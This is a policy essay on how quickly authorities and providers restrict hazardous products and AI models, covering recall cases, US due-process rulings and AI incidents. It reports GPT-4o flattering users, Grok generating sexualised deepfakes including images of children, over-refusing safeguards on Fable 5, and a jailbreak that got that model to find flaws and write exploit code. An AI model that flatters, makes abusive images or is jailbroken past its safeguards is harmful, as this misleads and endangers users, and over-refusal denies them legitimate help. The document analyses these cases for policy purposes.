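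Most of the time in the ARC case passed before NHTSA asked for a recall. The agency had been investigating for more than seven years when it made the request. ARC took 14 days to refuse, which forced NHTSA into the formal procedure. In the 20 months after the request, the agency reached a decision, restated it and stepped back from it.

ARC and the carmakers had a serious argument that the evidence was thin. NHTSA linked the inflators to at least seven injuries and two deaths in the United States and Canada since 2009, a small number for about 50 million inflators. Several carmakers told the agency that none of the millions of inflators in their vehicles had ruptured, according to CBT News' *NHTSA investigates defective airbag inflators in 49 million vehicles*. A recall on that scale would also take mechanics' time and replacement parts that more dangerous cars might need.

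The carmakers' figure is less reassuring than it seems, because most inflators never go off. An inflator that has sat unused in a steering wheel for ten years gives little indication of how it would behave in a crash. NHTSA similarly argued that only a crash reveals which inflators will fail. The facts are hard to establish, but waiting doesn't make this much easier unless someone tests inflators in the meantime.

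NHTSA can finish the formal steps quickly. In April 2026 it dealt with inflators that were marked with the name of DTN, a Chinese manufacturer, and had probably been imported illegally. It knew of 12 ruptures, which had killed ten people and severely injured two (NHTSA, 2026). It published its initial decision on 6 April, accepted public comments until 17 April and ordered a recall on 29 April. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*, this was the agency's first such order in decades, so it had still not ordered a recall of ARC's inflators by then.

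The final stage of the DTN case took 23 days, though NHTSA had begun receiving reports in 2023. The evidence was much stronger than in the ARC case, and the opposition was weaker. The agency recorded DTN's reply that the inflators might be counterfeit. No group of large carmakers stood to pay for tens of millions of replacements.

### Amazon

Between January 2020 and March 2021, CPSC told Amazon about dangerous products that other companies were selling on its website. The products included hair dryers that lacked protection against electrocution, carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound an alarm, and children's sleepwear that did not meet flammability rules. The sellers owned the products, but Amazon stored and delivered them through its Fulfillment by Amazon service.

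According to Amazon's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), the company stopped the sales soon after each warning and destroyed its remaining stock. It emailed all 376,009 buyers, told them to dispose of the products, and credited their accounts with more than $21 million. CPSC still began a formal case on 14 July 2021 to make Amazon carry out a recall on the agency's terms.

Amazon and CPSC agreed that the products were hazardous but disagreed about whether Amazon was a distributor, which CPSC can order to recall a product, or a third-party logistics provider, which it can't. The law defines a logistics provider as a company that "solely receives, holds, or otherwise transports" products it does not own. CPSC decided on 29 July 2024 that Amazon did considerably more than this, and issued its final order on 16 January 2025. Amazon sued on 14 March.

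A federal court in Maryland ruled for CPSC and dismissed Amazon's suit on 24 November 2026, the agency announced. The ruling came five years and four months after the agency filed its case. Amazon is reviewing its options, according to Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026).

Amazon lost, but its objections were not frivolous. The agency's acting chairman had admitted in 2021 that the "statute is not perfectly clear" on whether it covered the delivery service. Amazon could also fairly object that the commission both brought the case and decided it, even where the law allows this. However, only one of the commissioners who decided the case had been in office when it began. Amazon also argued that if refunds counted only when CPSC ordered them, customers would have waited until 2025 for money they had received by 2022.

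CPSC had good reason to want more than refunds. Amazon described its response as 100% effective by the agency's usual measures, but a buyer could take the credit and keep using the hair dryer. The January 2025 order, summarised in CPSC's *Amazon Ordered to Implement Notification and Refund Remedies*, links refunds to the return or destruction of the product. This measures uptake better, though it becomes less useful each year as people move, forget the purchase or give the product away.

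Amazon's conduct looks mostly honest when judged by whether users were protected during the dispute. It stopped the sales and warned the buyers before contesting the agency's authority. A firm that made the same legal argument about the meaning of "distributor" while still selling the detectors would have put far more people at risk.

### Delay by agencies

A firm that requests a hearing starts a process whose length the agency largely controls, so the delay is hard to divide exactly between them. Still, the agencies were responsible for a large share of it in all three cases.

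In the Amazon case, the agency's proceedings took 42 of the 64 months, and the lawsuit took 20. CPSC's *Decision and Order Approving Notification and Action Plan* describes the period after the July 2024 decision, when the two sides had to file their views on how the recall should work. The agency granted Amazon's request for three more days. Amazon filed its last reply on 24 September, and the commission issued its order 114 days later.

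Agencies can be slow with documents as well. Amazon complained that it had repeatedly asked for CPSC's test results before the case began but received the evidence only during the proceedings. It also spent more than two years seeking records of CPSC's earlier cases under freedom of information law, and many arrived long after both sides had finished their written arguments. A firm that can't see the evidence against it has a good reason to ask for more time, so an agency that is slow to disclose documents prolongs its own case.

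In February 2025 CPSC agreed to suspend its recall order until 14 days after the court's final judgment. Product Safety Letter's *Amazon Repeats View that Anti-Firing Restriction Negates CPSC Actions* (2025) reported that Amazon used the suspension against the agency, which had called the measures necessary to protect the public. The suspension was easier to defend than it would have been for a product still on sale, but it removed any pressure on Amazon to finish quickly. Both sides then prolonged the wait by asking for more time to discuss a settlement. Product Safety Letter's *Amazon-CPSC Settlement Pushed Back to at Least April* (2026) described one such joint request, which the judge granted in February 2026. Unless Amazon obtains another suspension, the order should take effect on 8 December 2026.

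Officials often have understandable reasons for going slowly. A court can overturn a decision that an agency explained badly, as CPSC learned from Dreamland Baby, and a failed case against 50 million inflators would be a very public defeat. But extra caution does an agency little harm, because the people hurt in the meantime rarely know it was still considering the case.

Agencies also leave some of their faster powers unused. Under the U.S. Code, once CPSC has begun a case for a mandatory recall, it can ask a court to stop sales of the product until the case ends. Each order lasts up to 30 days, and the agency can apply to extend it. The firm keeps its right to a full hearing.

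For imminent hazards, the agency can go straight to court. In July 2026, the government asked a federal court in Washington to block imports and sales of Lakkzoom immersion water heaters, which by then had allegedly caused hundreds of home fires. Law360's *US Seeks Mandatory Recall Of Immersion Water Heaters* described the legal provision behind the request as rarely used.

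## Acting first and hearing objections afterwards

A firm gains nothing by delaying a hearing if the authority has already restricted its product. But if the authority is wrong, the firm may lose sales and its customers may lose a product they rely on before the mistake is corrected. US courts have been deciding for well over a century when an authority may act before hearing objections.

### The US cases

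The US Constitution forbids the government from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law, which generally means a hearing first. A dissenting opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mackey v. Montrym* quotes the usual rule, from an earlier case about drivers' licences, that the hearing comes first "except in emergency situations". Judges have interpreted that exception very broadly.

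On 2 October 1906, Chicago health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold storage warehouse, claiming the meat had gone bad. A city ordinance required them to destroy such food at once. The warehouse company replied that the poultry was sound and would keep for three months, so there was plenty of time for a hearing. When the company refused to hand over the barrels, the inspectors stopped all goods from entering or leaving the warehouse.

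In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ordinance. The judges reasoned that if a hearing always had to come first, someone would have to guard the poultry in the meantime, perhaps indefinitely. The owner could sue for damages afterwards, and the officials would then have to prove to a jury that the food had been unfit to eat. The Court thought blocking the whole warehouse was "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", although the company had not pressed that point.

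The company's lawyers objected that once the city had destroyed the poultry, nobody could prove it had been sound. Suspending an AI model doesn't cause this problem, because the provider can keep the model and its records as evidence for a later hearing.

The next case involved Nutrilite, a food supplement made of alfalfa, watercress, parsley and vitamins. Nobody considered it dangerous. Its salesmen used a booklet that in 1947 claimed it had "cured or greatly helped" dozens of conditions, including asthma, deafness and lack of ambition. The company later removed the direct claims of cures, but officials still thought the booklet misled buyers. Between September and December 1948 the government seized shipments eleven times without a hearing.

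In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc.* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the government to seize a company's products before hearing its objections. The Court accepted that such seizures could do a business irreparable damage, but each one led to a court case with a full hearing, and the company could combine the cases into one trial. The Court held that a hearing at some stage was enough where only property was at stake. Congress had weighed the risk to buyers against a temporary interference with sales, and the Court deferred to its decision.

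Justice Jackson dissented because the majority had ignored the trial court's findings. That court had found that officials brought cases in widely separated parts of the country to harass the company, and that they meant the publicity to hurt its business before any judge could try the issues. There was no emergency, since Nutrilite had been on sale for years with the officials' knowledge.

The test that courts use today comes from a dispute over disability benefits. In 1972 a state agency reviewed George Eldridge's medical reports and told him by letter that it thought he was no longer disabled. He disputed this in writing, but the agency stopped his payments. Eldridge argued that he should have had a hearing in front of an official first. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set out three factors for deciding such claims:

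- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk that the existing procedure leads to a wrong decision, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the extra safeguard

The Court ruled against Eldridge because he would receive back pay if he won his appeal, the decision to stop his payments depended mostly on doctors' written reports, and he had already had a chance to respond. The Court also expected that most people would demand a hearing if their payments continued until it took place. A firm that can keep selling its product until a hearing has the same incentive to demand one.

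The two sides disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes. The opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, gives reversal rates from 3.3% overall to 58.6% for one group of appealed decisions. Neither figure is the true error rate, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some people who wrongly lose their benefits never appeal.

John Barchi trained racehorses in New York. In June 1976 his horse Be Alert finished second, and a urine test then showed a drug in its system. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him. The state suspended him for 15 days under a rule that presumed a trainer was at least negligent if his horse had been drugged.

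In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the state could suspend Barchi, a racehorse trainer, before giving him a hearing. An expert's test result was enough to justify a temporary suspension, even though it could be wrong and nobody had yet challenged it. But the suspension was unconstitutional because the law set no date for the hearing and gave the racing board up to 30 days afterwards to decide. Barchi could easily have served his full 15-day suspension before the state had to prove anything. A separate opinion noted the trial court's finding that even a short suspension can irreparably damage a trainer's livelihood.

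In December 1986 a grand jury indicted Mallen, the president of a small Iowa bank, for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC suspended him the next month without first holding a hearing. By law it had to hear him within 30 days of his request and decide within another 60. It scheduled the hearing for 19 days after he asked, but he sued before it took place.

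The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988) unanimously upheld the FDIC's procedure for suspending an indicted banker before a hearing. The FDIC had an important interest in protecting depositors, and the indictment gave "substantial assurance" that the suspension was not baseless. The Court said the acceptable wait for a hearing and decision depends on how much the delay hurts the person, why the government needs the time, and how likely the first decision is to be wrong. Ninety days would usually be acceptable for an indicted banker. If a jury acquitted him, the suspension would end.

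### What the cases allow

An authority may act before holding a hearing if waiting would be dangerous, it has some reliable evidence, and a prompt hearing follows. The Nutrilite case fits this rule least well, because the product was harmless and the Court let Congress decide what was urgent. In 1997 the U.S. Supreme Court again applied the three factors from Eldridge's case, and ruled that public employees are not always entitled to notice and a hearing before being suspended without pay.

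The Constitution limits an agency's power to act before hearing objections but doesn't grant that power. Even when a hazard is imminent, the U.S. Code requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to ask a court for temporary relief.

### Weighing the evidence against the cost

The legal rule doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be or how serious the danger. A simple comparison helps. Let *p* be the probability that the allegation is true, *H* the harm that a restriction would prevent each day if it is true, and *C* the cost of the restriction each day. Acting first is justified when:

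*pH* > *C*

Users lose the product whether or not the allegation is true, so that loss, *C*, counts in both cases. Acting first is justified only if the probability that the allegation is true exceeds *C*/*H*, where *H* is the harm the restriction would prevent if it is true. A restriction that causes little loss and applies to a very dangerous product therefore needs less evidence than one that causes a large loss and applies to a mildly harmful product.

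Suppose a hosted chatbot has an alleged fault in one function that, if real, would cause 100 serious harms a day. Harm and cost must be in the same unit for the formula, so suppose each serious harm counts as $50,000, for a total of $5 million a day. The other figures in the table are also invented.

| Measure | Daily harm prevented if the allegation is true | Daily cost | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
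| Warn users about the function | $1 million | $50,000 | Over 5% |
| Block the function | $5 million | $1 million | Over 20% |
| Shut down the whole chatbot | $5 million | $20 million | Never justified |

If the allegation has a 30% chance of being true, blocking the function prevents an expected $1.5 million of harm a day at a cost of $1 million. At 10%, the block would cost more than the expected harm it prevents, but a warning would still be worthwhile. The shutdown would cost more than the harm it prevents even if the allegation were certain to be true.

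An authority that acts on allegations with a 30% chance of being true should expect seven in ten of them to be false. A fire brigade may similarly evacuate buildings for alarms that usually turn out to be false. But a provider that loses business over a false allegation has a strong claim to a quick hearing.

#### When the harm is uncertain

An authority rarely knows *H* precisely, so it should use the average of the possible values, weighted by likelihood. Suppose that if the allegation is true, the fault has a 90% chance of causing $1 million of harm a day and a 10% chance of causing $50 million. The weighted average is $5.9 million a day. At a 30% probability that the allegation is true, the expected harm is $1.77 million a day, which justifies the $1 million block. An authority that used only the most likely value would calculate an expected harm of $300,000 a day and leave the function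 on.

This reasoning is easy to abuse. If the alleged harm is large enough, even a 0.1% probability can justify almost any restriction, and anyone can allege a catastrophe. The courts' demand for reliable evidence is useful as a separate condition. An authority should have something like a laboratory test or a reproduced fault before it multiplies the probability of the harm by its size.

#### When the harm is irreversible

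The state could send Eldridge his missing payments later, but nobody can reverse a death. An authority should therefore give extra weight to harm that money can't repair, on both sides of the comparison. A small provider can permanently lose its customers because of a short suspension, and a patient may come to harm if a hospital loses a tool it relies on.

Sometimes waiting also removes the chance to act later. An authority that decides not to restrict a hosted model on Thursday can still do so on Friday, but it can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Suppose postponing a release for ten days costs $10 million, and there is a 10% chance that the model would cause $500 million of harm after release, making the expected harm $50 million. The postponement is worthwhile if ten days are enough to find out whether the allegation is true, but if the authority will know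 no more by then, it has only delayed the same decision.

#### Why a quick hearing helps both sides

An authority can wrongly restrict a safe product or wrongly leave a dangerous one in use. The harm from either mistake grows every day until someone corrects it. The table uses the figures for blocking the chatbot's function.

| Days until the hearing corrects the mistake | Cost if the authority blocked a safe function | Harm if the authority left a dangerous function on |
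|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5 million | $25 million |
| 30 | $30 million | $150 million |
| 90 | $90 million | $450 million |

A rushed hearing can produce mistakes. In Mallen's case, the Court pointed out that a suspended banker also has an interest in a careful decision. One solution is to check within days whether there is enough evidence for the temporary restriction, and take longer over the final decision.

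### How a high threshold defeats an interim power

Britain's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, ask a court for "business disruption measures" against an online service, such as an order telling broadband companies to block it. Ofcom can also seek these measures on an interim basis, but it finds that power hard to use. To get an interim order, it must show that the service is likely to be breaking its duties and that the harm is too serious to wait for the end of the investigation.

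A House of Lords committee questioned Ofcom in September 2026, after critics called its approach "slow" and "reactive" (UK Parliament, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026). Oliver Griffiths, Ofcom's head of online safety, wrote to the committee on 6 October that, in practice, showing that a breach is likely takes about as much evidence as a full order (Griffiths, *Online Safety Act*, 2026). By the time Ofcom has that evidence, an interim order can save little of the investigation time it was meant to save.

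If "likely" means a probability above 50%, Ofcom could not block the chatbot's function in the example, where the probability is 30%. It would have to leave the function on while it gathered more evidence, even though, by the formula, blocking it would prevent more harm than it caused.

Griffiths suggested that Ofcom should be able to apply when it has "grounds to suspect" a breach, the case is urgent and the public interest is at risk of serious harm. But he warned that a court-led process would still not be particularly fast. The committee might therefore consider letting Ofcom itself order a provider to take interim action in urgent cases, with "appropriate limits and safeguards".

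Griffiths also explained that Ofcom can start the court process only while a breach continues, so a site can avoid an order by blocking British users or going offline, even if it could easily return. He proposed orders that would cover this situation, and clearer rules for extending an order to copies of a blocked site without going back to court.

Fines are a poor substitute for early action against services like these. Ofcom has imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million, but only two providers have paid, and their £135,000 is about 2% of the total. Most of the services it has pursued so far are small and based abroad, so larger companies would probably pay more reliably.

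Even when Ofcom moves quickly, its ordinary process takes months. In January 2026 it contacted the social media platform X about sexual deepfakes made with the Grok chatbot, and it opened an investigation a week later. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) was still gathering evidence. It would have to issue a provisional decision and give X a full opportunity to respond before making a final decision against the company. Meanwhile, X said it had taken measures to address the problem.

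The high threshold has a purpose, however. Ofcom told the Lords committee that it has to consult, gather robust evidence, respect human rights law and hear from firms. In a 2026 blog post on internet law, *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, Graham Smith considered such constraints inevitable when a law gives a regulator so much discretion. A lower threshold removes some of that protection, so other safeguards have to replace it. The EU's interim measures for AI models raise the same issue.

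### Objections and safeguards

The simplest objection to acting first is that an authority relying on early evidence will often be wrong. The tomato growers who lost sales in the 2008 salmonella outbreak had done nothing to cause it. Acting narrowly limits the damage from these mistakes. Chicago's inspectors could have taken the 47 barrels without closing a warehouse that held about $2 million of other goods. Similarly, an authority can often block one function of a model without taking the whole model offline.

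Political misuse is harder to prevent, because an official who wants to punish a company can usually find a safety concern to cite. If Jackson was right about Nutrilite, the officials followed the statute and still used it to harass the company. To make misuse harder, the authority should put in writing, on the day it acts, the fault, the evidence and the harm it expects, so that it can't easily invent a better justification later. Anthropic said the government's June 2026 letter to the company lacked specific details. If so, the order would be difficult to challenge on the facts.

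Restrictions can also burden lawful speech. Ofcom said it was unlikely to seek blocking orders routinely because they might affect freedom of expression. The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which advises Ofcom on false information, warned that overreacting to false information may be a greater threat than the information itself. The US cases offer limited guidance here because the Court in the Nutrilite case was discussing situations where "only property rights" were at stake.

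Companies may also restrict too much without being ordered to, to stay out of trouble. Irandoost and Parry's *Unintended consequences of the Online Safety Act for lawful participation* describes what BBC journalists found after new child-safety duties took effect in July 2025. X had restricted a video of a man searching rubble in Gaza for his family, although it showed no bodies or graphic images. X had also restricted a parliamentary speech that anyone could watch on Parliament's website. X removed the warning from the Gaza video after the BBC contacted the company.

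An AI provider that fears a sudden suspension might make its model refuse users' lawful requests. Officials should therefore give written reasons even for informal requests, because otherwise the provider and its users have no order to challenge. When a restriction affects speech, the authority should limit it to a defined harmful function, such as making sexual images of real people, and avoid general instructions about a topic or viewpoint.

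A fast review protects against all of these problems, but only if the reviewer is independent of the officials who imposed the restriction and has the power to lift it. The review must also come early enough to matter. A hearing on day 20 would have been too late to help Barchi, while Mallen could still have got his job back on day 90.

An expiry date stops a temporary restriction from becoming permanent through neglect. The FDIC's law set no expiry date for suspensions. The agency had 60 days after the hearing to decide, but the suspension continued if it missed that deadline. With an expiry date, however, a provider could ask for postponements until the restriction lapsed, so the restriction should be extended by every extra day the provider requests. The FDIC's law had a similar rule. The hearing could be held after the 30-day limit only if the banker asked for the delay, and he stayed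 suspended in the meantime.

Compensation is the hardest safeguard to design. In the Chicago case, the officials could have been sued if the poultry had been sound, and that risk would make many officials too cautious. Payment from public funds avoids this but can be expensive. If the authority blocked the chatbot's function when the allegation had a 30% chance of being true, and paid the full cost whenever the allegation proved false, it would pay an average of $700,000 for each day of restriction. An authority with a small budget might then leave dangerous products in use.

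As a compromise, providers could bear the cost of a reasonable restriction until the hearing is due, and public funds could cover the cost of any later delay caused by the authority. This would give the authority a financial reason to hold the hearing on time. The authority should also pay for the earlier days if it acted without reliable evidence or restricted far more than it needed to. Deployers need a similar right to claim compensation, since a hospital or small business can lose money when a model goes offline, even if the fault wasn't theirs.

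## How quickly AI models have been withdrawn or repaired so far

Providers have corrected most of the best-known AI failures without being ordered to, usually within days. These cases drew heavy press coverage, so they probably show providers at their fastest, and faults that get no coverage may last much longer.

### Corrections that providers chose to make

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter, on 23 March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours later. In November 2022 Meta released a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for scientific work. The model wrote convincing but false articles, and Meta removed the demonstration after two days, though the model's parameters stayed available to researchers.

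Google added image generation to its chatbot, now called Gemini, at the start of February 2024. Users complained about historical errors, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google paused the generation of all images of people on 22 February, within days of the complaints spreading. The pause was quick because it did not depend on a repair. The repair took another six months, and the feature began to return only on 28 August.

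An update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's detailed review of the failure, the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025 and had recognised the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the model's standing instructions as an interim measure. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

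According to the review, some expert testers had said before release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. Its other tests looked good and users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it. The update also used users' thumbs-up ratings in training, which may have made the flattery worse. Sharma and colleagues also found, in a study of Claude, that such ratings can encourage flattery.

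### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, a sister company of the social media platform X. People could use it inside X, through a separate app and website, or by tagging the @Grok account, which replied in public. Journalists reported as early as May 2025 that people were using it to undress women in photographs. The problem grew much larger that December, after xAI added a button for editing other people's pictures on X.

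The main dates for the companies' response come from *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's report on whether they had broken Canadian privacy law.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23–24 December 2025 | xAI adds the edit button |
| 28 December | X and xAI learn of the problem, by their own account, and X starts its crisis protocol |
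| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom contacts X |
| 8 January | xAI blocks sexualised images of real people on the @Grok account, and limits the account's image generation to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | xAI extends its block on sexualised images to Grok inside X and to the standalone service |
| 15 January | Canada's Privacy Commissioner opens an investigation |
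| 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |

Discovery took four or five days measured from the launch of the edit button, or about seven months measured from the first press reports. Reporting took almost no time because the images and the complaints about them were public. X and xAI then took 11 days to restrict @Grok and 17 to restrict the other two routes.

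X described the episode as evidence that its incident protocol worked. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada disagreed and called the response insufficient and untimely.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. That is roughly 270,000 images a day, about 2,100 of them of children. Press reports gave a lower estimate of 1.8 million, and the commissioner did not endorse any figure. On either estimate, X and xAI could have prevented a large number of these images by switching off image generation on 28 December and building their filters afterwards.

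#### Whether the restrictions worked

The first restriction left obvious gaps. After 8 January, people who did not pay could still make images with the edit button or the standalone app.

AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, examined 20,000 images that Grok had made in the last week of December. More than half showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January the share in its sample had fallen to close to 10%. This measure also includes harmless pictures, such as invented people on a beach. X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada in March that violations had dropped by about half, but did not say how many there had been. xAI had no reliable way to count harmful images on the standalone service.

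Stopping new images also doesn't remove existing ones. In June 2026 Grok was still hosting explicit deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Users may also have saved or shared images that xAI can no longer delete.

#### Warnings before the launch

Both companies had assessed their risks but missed this one. In its privacy assessment, xAI treated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a "low" risk, given its safeguards, and did not cover @Grok separately. xAI said the account only gave people another way to use existing features. The commissioner objected that @Grok's replies were public by default, which made any harmful image much more damaging.

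X also had to assess risks under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cited internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

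### What the authorities did about Grok

Ofcom acted quickly, contacting X on Monday 5 January. According to Ofcom (2026), it gave the company until Friday to explain how it was protecting British users. X replied on time, and Ofcom opened its formal investigation the next Monday. The first restriction on @Grok came three days after Ofcom's message. The message may have helped prompt it, but French ministers had already reported Grok to prosecutors, and the press was covering the story every day.

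On 3 February Ofcom warned that such investigations take "typically months". It had sent X legally binding requests for information in the week after opening the case, and more followed. Ofcom defended its procedure, including X's right to respond, as a way to ensure its decisions are "robust, effective, and that they stick". This is a fair point, since a company as combative as X would probably challenge a weak decision in court.

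The investigation has moved slowly since then. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that on 17 February Ofcom announced an audit of X and Grok, in which its researchers would use Ofcom-managed accounts and devices. The next major change came on 14 October, when Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and stopped assessing X's duties to protect children from harmful content.

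Nine months into its investigation of X, Ofcom was still deciding whether it had grounds for a provisional decision, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It promised another update before the end of the year.

The investigation has led to one repair. Ofcom found that people using some accounts could view pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that started the case, but the repair shows that a regulator can sometimes get a fault fixed by telling the company about it, long before any formal decision.

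#### The gap around standalone chatbots

Ofcom investigated X but not xAI, because Britain's Online Safety Act covers only some chatbots. Ofcom explained that the Act does not apply to a chatbot at all if three things are true:

- people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users
- it does not search several websites or databases to write its answers
- it cannot generate pornography

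Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it covers only some of what the chatbot makes. It generally applies to an image created without an internet search only if the image is pornographic or other users of the chatbot can see it. For pornography, the service must check users' ages. Ofcom could therefore ask whether children were able to reach pornography on standalone Grok, but it could not investigate the service for creating illegal images.

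This split did not match how people used Grok. The edit button on X sent them to the standalone website, where Grok altered the picture, and they could then post the result on X. Ofcom could regulate the posting but not the creation of the image. If xAI had fixed only the parts Ofcom could regulate, people could still have made the same images privately.

#### Canada and the European Union

Canada's Privacy Commissioner finished much sooner than Ofcom, in 147 days, although X and xAI had a chance to answer preliminary findings. The commissioner saved time by dealing with both companies in one report. The report, published on 11 June, found that they had broken the law by using people's photographs to make sexualised deepfakes without valid consent.

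The commissioner advised the companies to suspend Grok's image tool immediately on every product until they could show that their safeguards worked. This would have put the burden of proof on the companies, as a protective default does. But the advice was not binding, and X and xAI kept the tool online, replying that their new safeguards made a suspension unnecessary. They accepted the other recommendations, including a yearly outside audit. The commissioner still considered the case unresolved because the companies had not shown that the safeguards were effective.

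The European Commission is examining whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform. X may also have had to send the Commission a special risk report before adding it, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026). As of 3 December, more than ten months after the Commission opened the case, Vergnolle was still urging it to reach a meaningful outcome.

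Data protection regulators in Britain and Ireland opened their own investigations in February.

These investigations would matter more for immediate safety if xAI had left everything running. They can still establish whether X should have caught the problem before launch, and a fine might make other companies more careful. But users also need to know whether a company's fix works, and they can't wait a year for a final decision to find out.

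#### The countries that blocked Grok first

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok before completing any long investigation. Indonesia restored access after 22 days. Malaysia restored it after 12 days, once X had added safeguards, and the Philippines after five, once xAI had agreed to remove certain tools.

It is hard to say how much the blocks achieved. xAI extended its restrictions to the standalone service on 14 January, three days after Malaysia acted, but by then Ofcom had opened its investigation and several other governments were threatening action. The Philippines imposed its block two days after that extension. The blocks also took the whole chatbot away from people who had never asked it for an image. But the companies were losing users while the blocks lasted, which gave them a reason to settle quickly, and Ofcom's investigation puts no such pressure on X.

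### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, especially against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department barring every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The department issued the order under export controls, which are rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners.

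Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable and Mythos for everyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at 12:25 am, so it took about seven hours at most. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

#### The dispute over the danger

The government feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or get past their safeguards, and use them for attacks. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify security flaws in software despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

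Anthropic accepted that the method worked but denied that it was serious. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models had found the same flaws. It also reports that every model tested could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from two competitors. Anthropic described the behaviour as routine defensive work that Fable 5 blocked only because the company had deliberately set its safeguards to refuse many harmless requests.

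Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, since it was losing access to its customers. But anyone with Amazon's report could check the claim fairly easily by giving the other models the same requests.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government on a fix. It trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to recognise the reported method. The new classifier blocks the method more than 99% of the time and passes the request to an older model. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which makes the product slightly less useful.

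Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the original and the new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This counts in the company's favour, although the account is its own. Strong safeguards can also have one serious weakness, so the testers' general verdict doesn't show how dangerous the Amazon method was.

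On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

#### What the order lacked

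There was no published standard for how dangerous a jailbreak had to be before the government would act. Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a shutdown, no leading company could release a new model, because all known safeguards have such weaknesses. The company may have exaggerated, but there was no rule anyone could cite to show that it was wrong.

In terms of the previous section's comparison, *pH* > *C*, the two sides disagreed about *H*, the harm that the shutdown would prevent. Both accepted that the bypass existed, so *p*, the probability that the allegation was true, was close to 100%. The shutdown prevented very little harm if attackers could get the same help from other models, but it could have prevented a lot if the bypass was a step towards the full abilities of Mythos 5. An evidence standard would have directed both sides to that question at the start.

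The government had reasons to hurry. The model was three days old, and Anthropic had earlier described the Mythos line as too dangerous for broad release. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, thought the company had brought the order on itself by describing its product "as a munition in every press release". Suspending a hosted model is reversible, whereas the harm from a successful attack on a hospital or power company may not be. These are good arguments for a short suspension on incomplete evidence, but they don't justify skipping a review afterwards.

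The order gave no details of the security concern, and on the day of the shutdown Anthropic had received the supporting evidence only verbally. The lack of stated reasons led many observers to suspect a political motive. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them without limits, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, wrote on X that he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

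Written reasons would have let outsiders compare the stated danger with the evidence, and let Anthropic start on the right repair that evening, though they would not have proved the government's good faith. Without them, the company had to work out which report the government was relying on.

Bove cites a *Politico* report that, before the order, the administration asked Anthropic to pull Fable voluntarily and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. If so, the company knew that officials were worried. But a provider can say little in response to a withdrawal request unless officials also share their evidence.

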